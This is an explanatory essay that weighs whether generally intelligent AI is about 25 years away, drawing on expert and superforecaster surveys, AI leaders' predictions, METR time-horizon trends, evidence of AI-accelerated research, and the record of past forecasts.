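Twenty-five years from December 2026 is December 2051. If generally intelligent AI arrives in 2028, a forecast that it would exist *by* December 2051 is right, but a forecast that it would arrive *about* then is wrong. People who say "AGI is 25 years away" usually mean "about", whereas a forecast question with a deadline means "by". Rapid progress makes "by 2051" more likely and "about 2051" less likely.

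### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most useful survey on this question, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record of predicting world politics. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

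The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey from April and May 2026. For the survey, an AGI was a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is people's performance in 2025.
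- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert saw an 80% chance of reaching this milestone before 2100. If it is reached, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without the assumption, which makes it sound like an even chance. Multiplying by 80% corrects this:

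| Experts' date | Chance if AGI comes this century | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. If the probability is spread evenly between the dates in the table, the experts' answers imply about a 41% chance of arrival by the end of 2051, but only a 15% chance of arrival within five years of that date, before or after. So even people whose median date is 2050 should think "about 2051" is probably wrong.

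Another problem is that the question asked when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it does. Observers already disagree about GPT-6 Astra. LEAP is also a three-year project, so there may be no panel to ask in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on an earlier LEAP survey after criticism of similar wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Predicting what share of panelists will hold an opinion is different from giving the probability that the opinion is true. Respondents who expect 30% of panelists to call progress "rapid" may be almost certain that it won't be.

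### The dates AI leaders give

Google DeepMind's leaders expect AGI much sooner. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg gave Minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Decoder reports that in an earlier interview he expected Full AGI three to six years after Minimal AGI, which would put Full AGI in the early 2030s. Kanchwala reports that earlier in 2026 Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which means by 2028 or 2029.

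Definitions explain part of the difference from the panel. Minimal AGI only has to do what most people can do, while LEAP's AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job, within a price limit. A person could therefore give Minimal AGI a 65% chance before 2028 and LEAP's AGI a 40% chance by 2050 without contradiction. Definitions also help to explain why AI Impacts' respondents gave 2047 for machines that can do every task.

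But definitions don't fully explain the gap between these forecasts. Legg's Full AGI and Hassabis's AGI include the achievements of the most exceptional people, which is arguably harder than reaching the 90th percentile, yet both men expect them nearly two decades before the panel's median date. LEAP's price limit and requirement of agreement might account for a few of those years. Most of the rest probably comes from disagreement about progress.

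Forecasters can also agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about how well benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. Across Epoch AI's respondents, though, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores, so forecasters disagree about the pace of progress too.

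A simple way to find where two people disagree is to ask both to predict next year's scores on the same test and the date of the same milestone. If their predicted scores match but their dates are 20 years apart, they disagree about what the test shows, and next year's results won't resolve their disagreement.

### The case that 25 years is too long

METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

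A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long as the Mythos horizon. The table shows when AI would reach a horizon that long at different growth rates.

| Rate of growth from May 2026 | Horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | Early 2029 |
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's older estimate | Late 2031 |
| Doubling every 2 years | About the start of 2045 |

The horizon would reach this mark by the end of 2051 even if it took about two years and nine months to double, on average. This is the best argument that 25 years is too long, because it holds even if progress slows a great deal.

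The measure's weakness is that it uses only software tasks that testers can mark. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to some of the conclusions people draw from it, such as that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. An AI could complete year-long programming projects and still be a poor manager or nurse. The measurements may also become less dependable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

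Evidence from actual work points the same way. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company examines how its coding agents affect its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
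| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On the shorter tasks, the odds of success nearly tripled in seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85. If they kept rising at that rate, agents would complete 71% of these tasks in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. However, these figures depend on which tasks researchers give agents. They understate progress if researchers assign harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent.

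The results are also uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. (Those hours are the agent's own working time, so the figure isn't comparable with the table.) People still set OpenAI's research priorities. Agents can also be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest spending reached $23,000 a day. That could be good value if the agents do the work of many people, but someone would have to check this under a definition with a price limit, such as LEAP's.

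### Whether AI research will keep speeding up

Progress could accelerate if AI systems do more of the research that improves AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

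Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than two. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
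2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays on its old path, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Discoveries at two to three times the old rate therefore need four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

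Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. If better models further speed up researchers, who then build even better models, the acceleration could compound. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The square-root relationship is also a reason for doubt. With the same computing power, doubling the pace of discovery again would take another fourfold increase in labour, plus more because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Acceleration compounds only if each generation of AI adds labour faster than the need for it grows. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but its finding doesn't cover the rest of the 25 years.

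The estimate of a doubling is also uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3, so a modest speed-up is possible in both cases. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim. These doubts don't make "about 2051" plausible, though, because progress at the old pace would already be fast and the case for a short timeline doesn't depend on a doubling.

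### The case that 25 years may be too short

People who expect AGI to take longer than 25 years usually argue that current systems lack something, often data efficiency, that more of the same training won't supply. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train a language model. If closing this gap takes a new idea, nobody can predict when someone will have it.

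The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 weaken this argument, since Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people did. But it did so after a huge amount of training, and it isn't clear that it could learn an unfamiliar profession as efficiently. The games also don't test whether it can retain what it learns over the long term, which may be a separate obstacle.

Even Hassabis thinks several abilities are still missing. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* responds to his list by questioning his confidence, and suggests forecasting separate problems instead of AGI as a whole. Its examples are continual learning, world models (internal models of how things behave), reasoning, planning at several levels of detail, and creative idea generation. If each of the five had an independent 85% chance of being solved by 2051, the chance of solving all five by then would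 be only 44%.

This exercise probably lengthens people's timelines, as its author expects, but the result may be too pessimistic. The problems aren't independent, because an AI that made researchers much more productive would help with all of them. If the problems could only be solved all together or not at all, the chance of solving them would still be 85%. There may also be ways around a problem, such as giving a model good notes instead of making lasting changes to it.

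Physical skill is a harder obstacle for forecasts that include it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes the view that an agent acting in the real world needs common sense that only interaction can teach, because writers leave out what they assume everyone knows. Watching video doesn't teach an agent how to act either. Robots can practise in simulations, but a simulation may leave out the details that cause trouble in a real kitchen. Still, AAAI's chapter on the subject reports "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level embodied agents so far.

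Forecast timelines for robots aren't necessarily very long. The discussion in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites a Metaculus date of mid-2032 for a general household robot. It also cites experts who predicted in 2020 and 2021 that machines could take over 47% of the time spent washing dishes within ten years. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so slow progress in robotics would delay a robot cook without delaying AGI as LEAP defines it.

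Reliability could take longer to achieve than the first impressive results suggest. For a task that requires 99.9% success, a system that succeeds 80% of the time would have to cut its failures from one in five to one in a thousand, a factor of 200. If failures halved every year, that would take almost eight years, so unreliability alone would delay AGI beyond 2051 only if improvement were much slower.

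Limits on computing power and energy are a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. A developer that tripled its computing power every year would need 59,000 times as much after ten years, along with enough chips, factories and power stations to supply it. Such growth has to end well before 2051, although better methods could continue to reduce the computing power needed. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts a slowdown, because developers can expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it takes up a small part of their computing budget.

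If rapid growth in computing power drives progress and then stops around 2030, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year should be highest in the next few years and lower afterwards. A forecaster could then give substantial chances to both the early 2030s and the second half of the century, with relatively little in between. The median of that forecast could be about 2051, even though that would be one of the least likely arrival dates.

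### The AAAI survey and what has happened since

The best-known evidence that researchers doubt current methods comes from AAAI's survey, published in March 2025. The Decoder reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics, and only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, so fewer than 475 people may have answered the one about scaling.

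Someone who thinks scaling will fail might expect a new method in 2035 or in 2135, so the answer doesn't imply a date. GESDA also assumes that scaling will meet fundamental barriers, so the 76% could accept its forecast without contradiction.

Many respondents also expected that AI would need to use symbolic methods more, which work with explicit rules and statements. Among those who answered the question on reasoning, 61.8% thought such methods would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

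Since then, AI has advanced faster than that scepticism would suggest. In March 2025, Todd identified four drivers of progress: training on large datasets, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before answering, and better software for agents. He now finds all four have kept working. Developers knew about all of them when AAAI published its survey, so current approaches had more room to improve than many respondents probably thought.

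But no system has met LEAP's definition, so the majority could still be right. The Decoder listed long-term planning, continuous learning and an understanding of the real world as weaknesses in 2025. OpenAI's agents now handle longer tasks, but the best models still trail people badly on questions about pictures and videos, and nobody has shown that they can keep improving at a job for months. Supporters of symbolic methods can also point out that agents get many of their best results by writing and running programs. A language model that does this could arguably count as either a scaled-up version of an old approach or the mixed system these researchers wanted. Either way, opinions from before the advances of 2026 are poor evidence about what current methods can do.

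### The case that no date can be estimated

A different objection applies to both short and long timelines. Lewis, who compares the Epoch index to IQ, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Without equal steps, statements such as "progress is exponential" or "AI is hitting a wall" have no clear meaning.

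For example, suppose the best models score 4, 5 and 6 on some scale in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and AGI requires a 10. A straight line through those scores reaches 10 in 2030. If we instead use 2 raised to the power of each score, the models score 16, 32 and 64, and AGI requires 1,024. A straight line through the last two scores then doesn't reach 1,024 until 2056. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so the ranking can't show which scale is right.

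The time horizon may have this problem too, even though it is measured in hours. The hours describe tasks, and going from one hour to two may be a much bigger or smaller advance than going from one month to two. Using a working year as the threshold for AGI is a guess, although it is a reasonable threshold for being able to do a year-long project.

The way forecasters revise their dates also raises doubts. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), the forecasters it tracks generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Good forecasters respond to news, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Long runs in one direction may mean that forecasters adjust too slowly or share the same mood.

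These are good reasons to distrust precise dates, but they don't make every probability equally reasonable. A forecaster can estimate a probability without a trend line. Suppose someone knows only that researchers have been trying to build general intelligence since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and have not succeeded in the 70 years since. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a 26% chance (25 ÷ 96) of success in the next 25 years. The starting year is arbitrary, and the estimate is probably too low because it ignores AI's progress over those 70 years. Even so, it gives someone who rejects every trend line little reason to call AGI by 2051 nearly impossible.

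### The record of past forecasts

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it. His forecast was wrong by decades even though he knew the field as well as anyone.

More recent predictions have also come too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts by September 2026, and only one had come true, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failed forecasts were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be too bold.

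Other forecasts have been too slow. Todd compared predictions with the progress of the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Many of the figures come from LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
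| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts were above average for the panel, so most of the others were even further off. The panel also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In the survey that produced the 2050 date, the median expert predicted an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours.

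The two groups of errors mostly concern different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. The predictions that were too early are mostly about jobs (radiologists, programmers and agents in the workforce), while those that were too late are mostly about test scores, mathematics and AI companies' revenue. Todd and most of the forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. A forecaster might therefore reasonably expect AI to pass tests sooner than panels predict and to replace workers later than company leaders predict. LEAP's definition of AGI falls between the two, because it requires a system that is on sale and good at whole occupations, but doesn't require that employers use it.

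Todd found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. Multiplying Hassabis's forecast of two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives a range from 2028 to 2035. But that factor is based on forecasts made over a short and unusually productive period. Simon expected machines to be able to do every kind of work within 20 years, and they still can't after 61 years, more than three times as long.

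Forecasts have erred in both directions, which is a reason to widen the range rather than move every date earlier or later. Even if AGI is assumed to come this century, the middle half of the LEAP experts' forecast covers 26 years, from 2039 to 2065. Anyone who gives a much narrower range needs evidence that Simon and the forecasters of 2025 didn't have.
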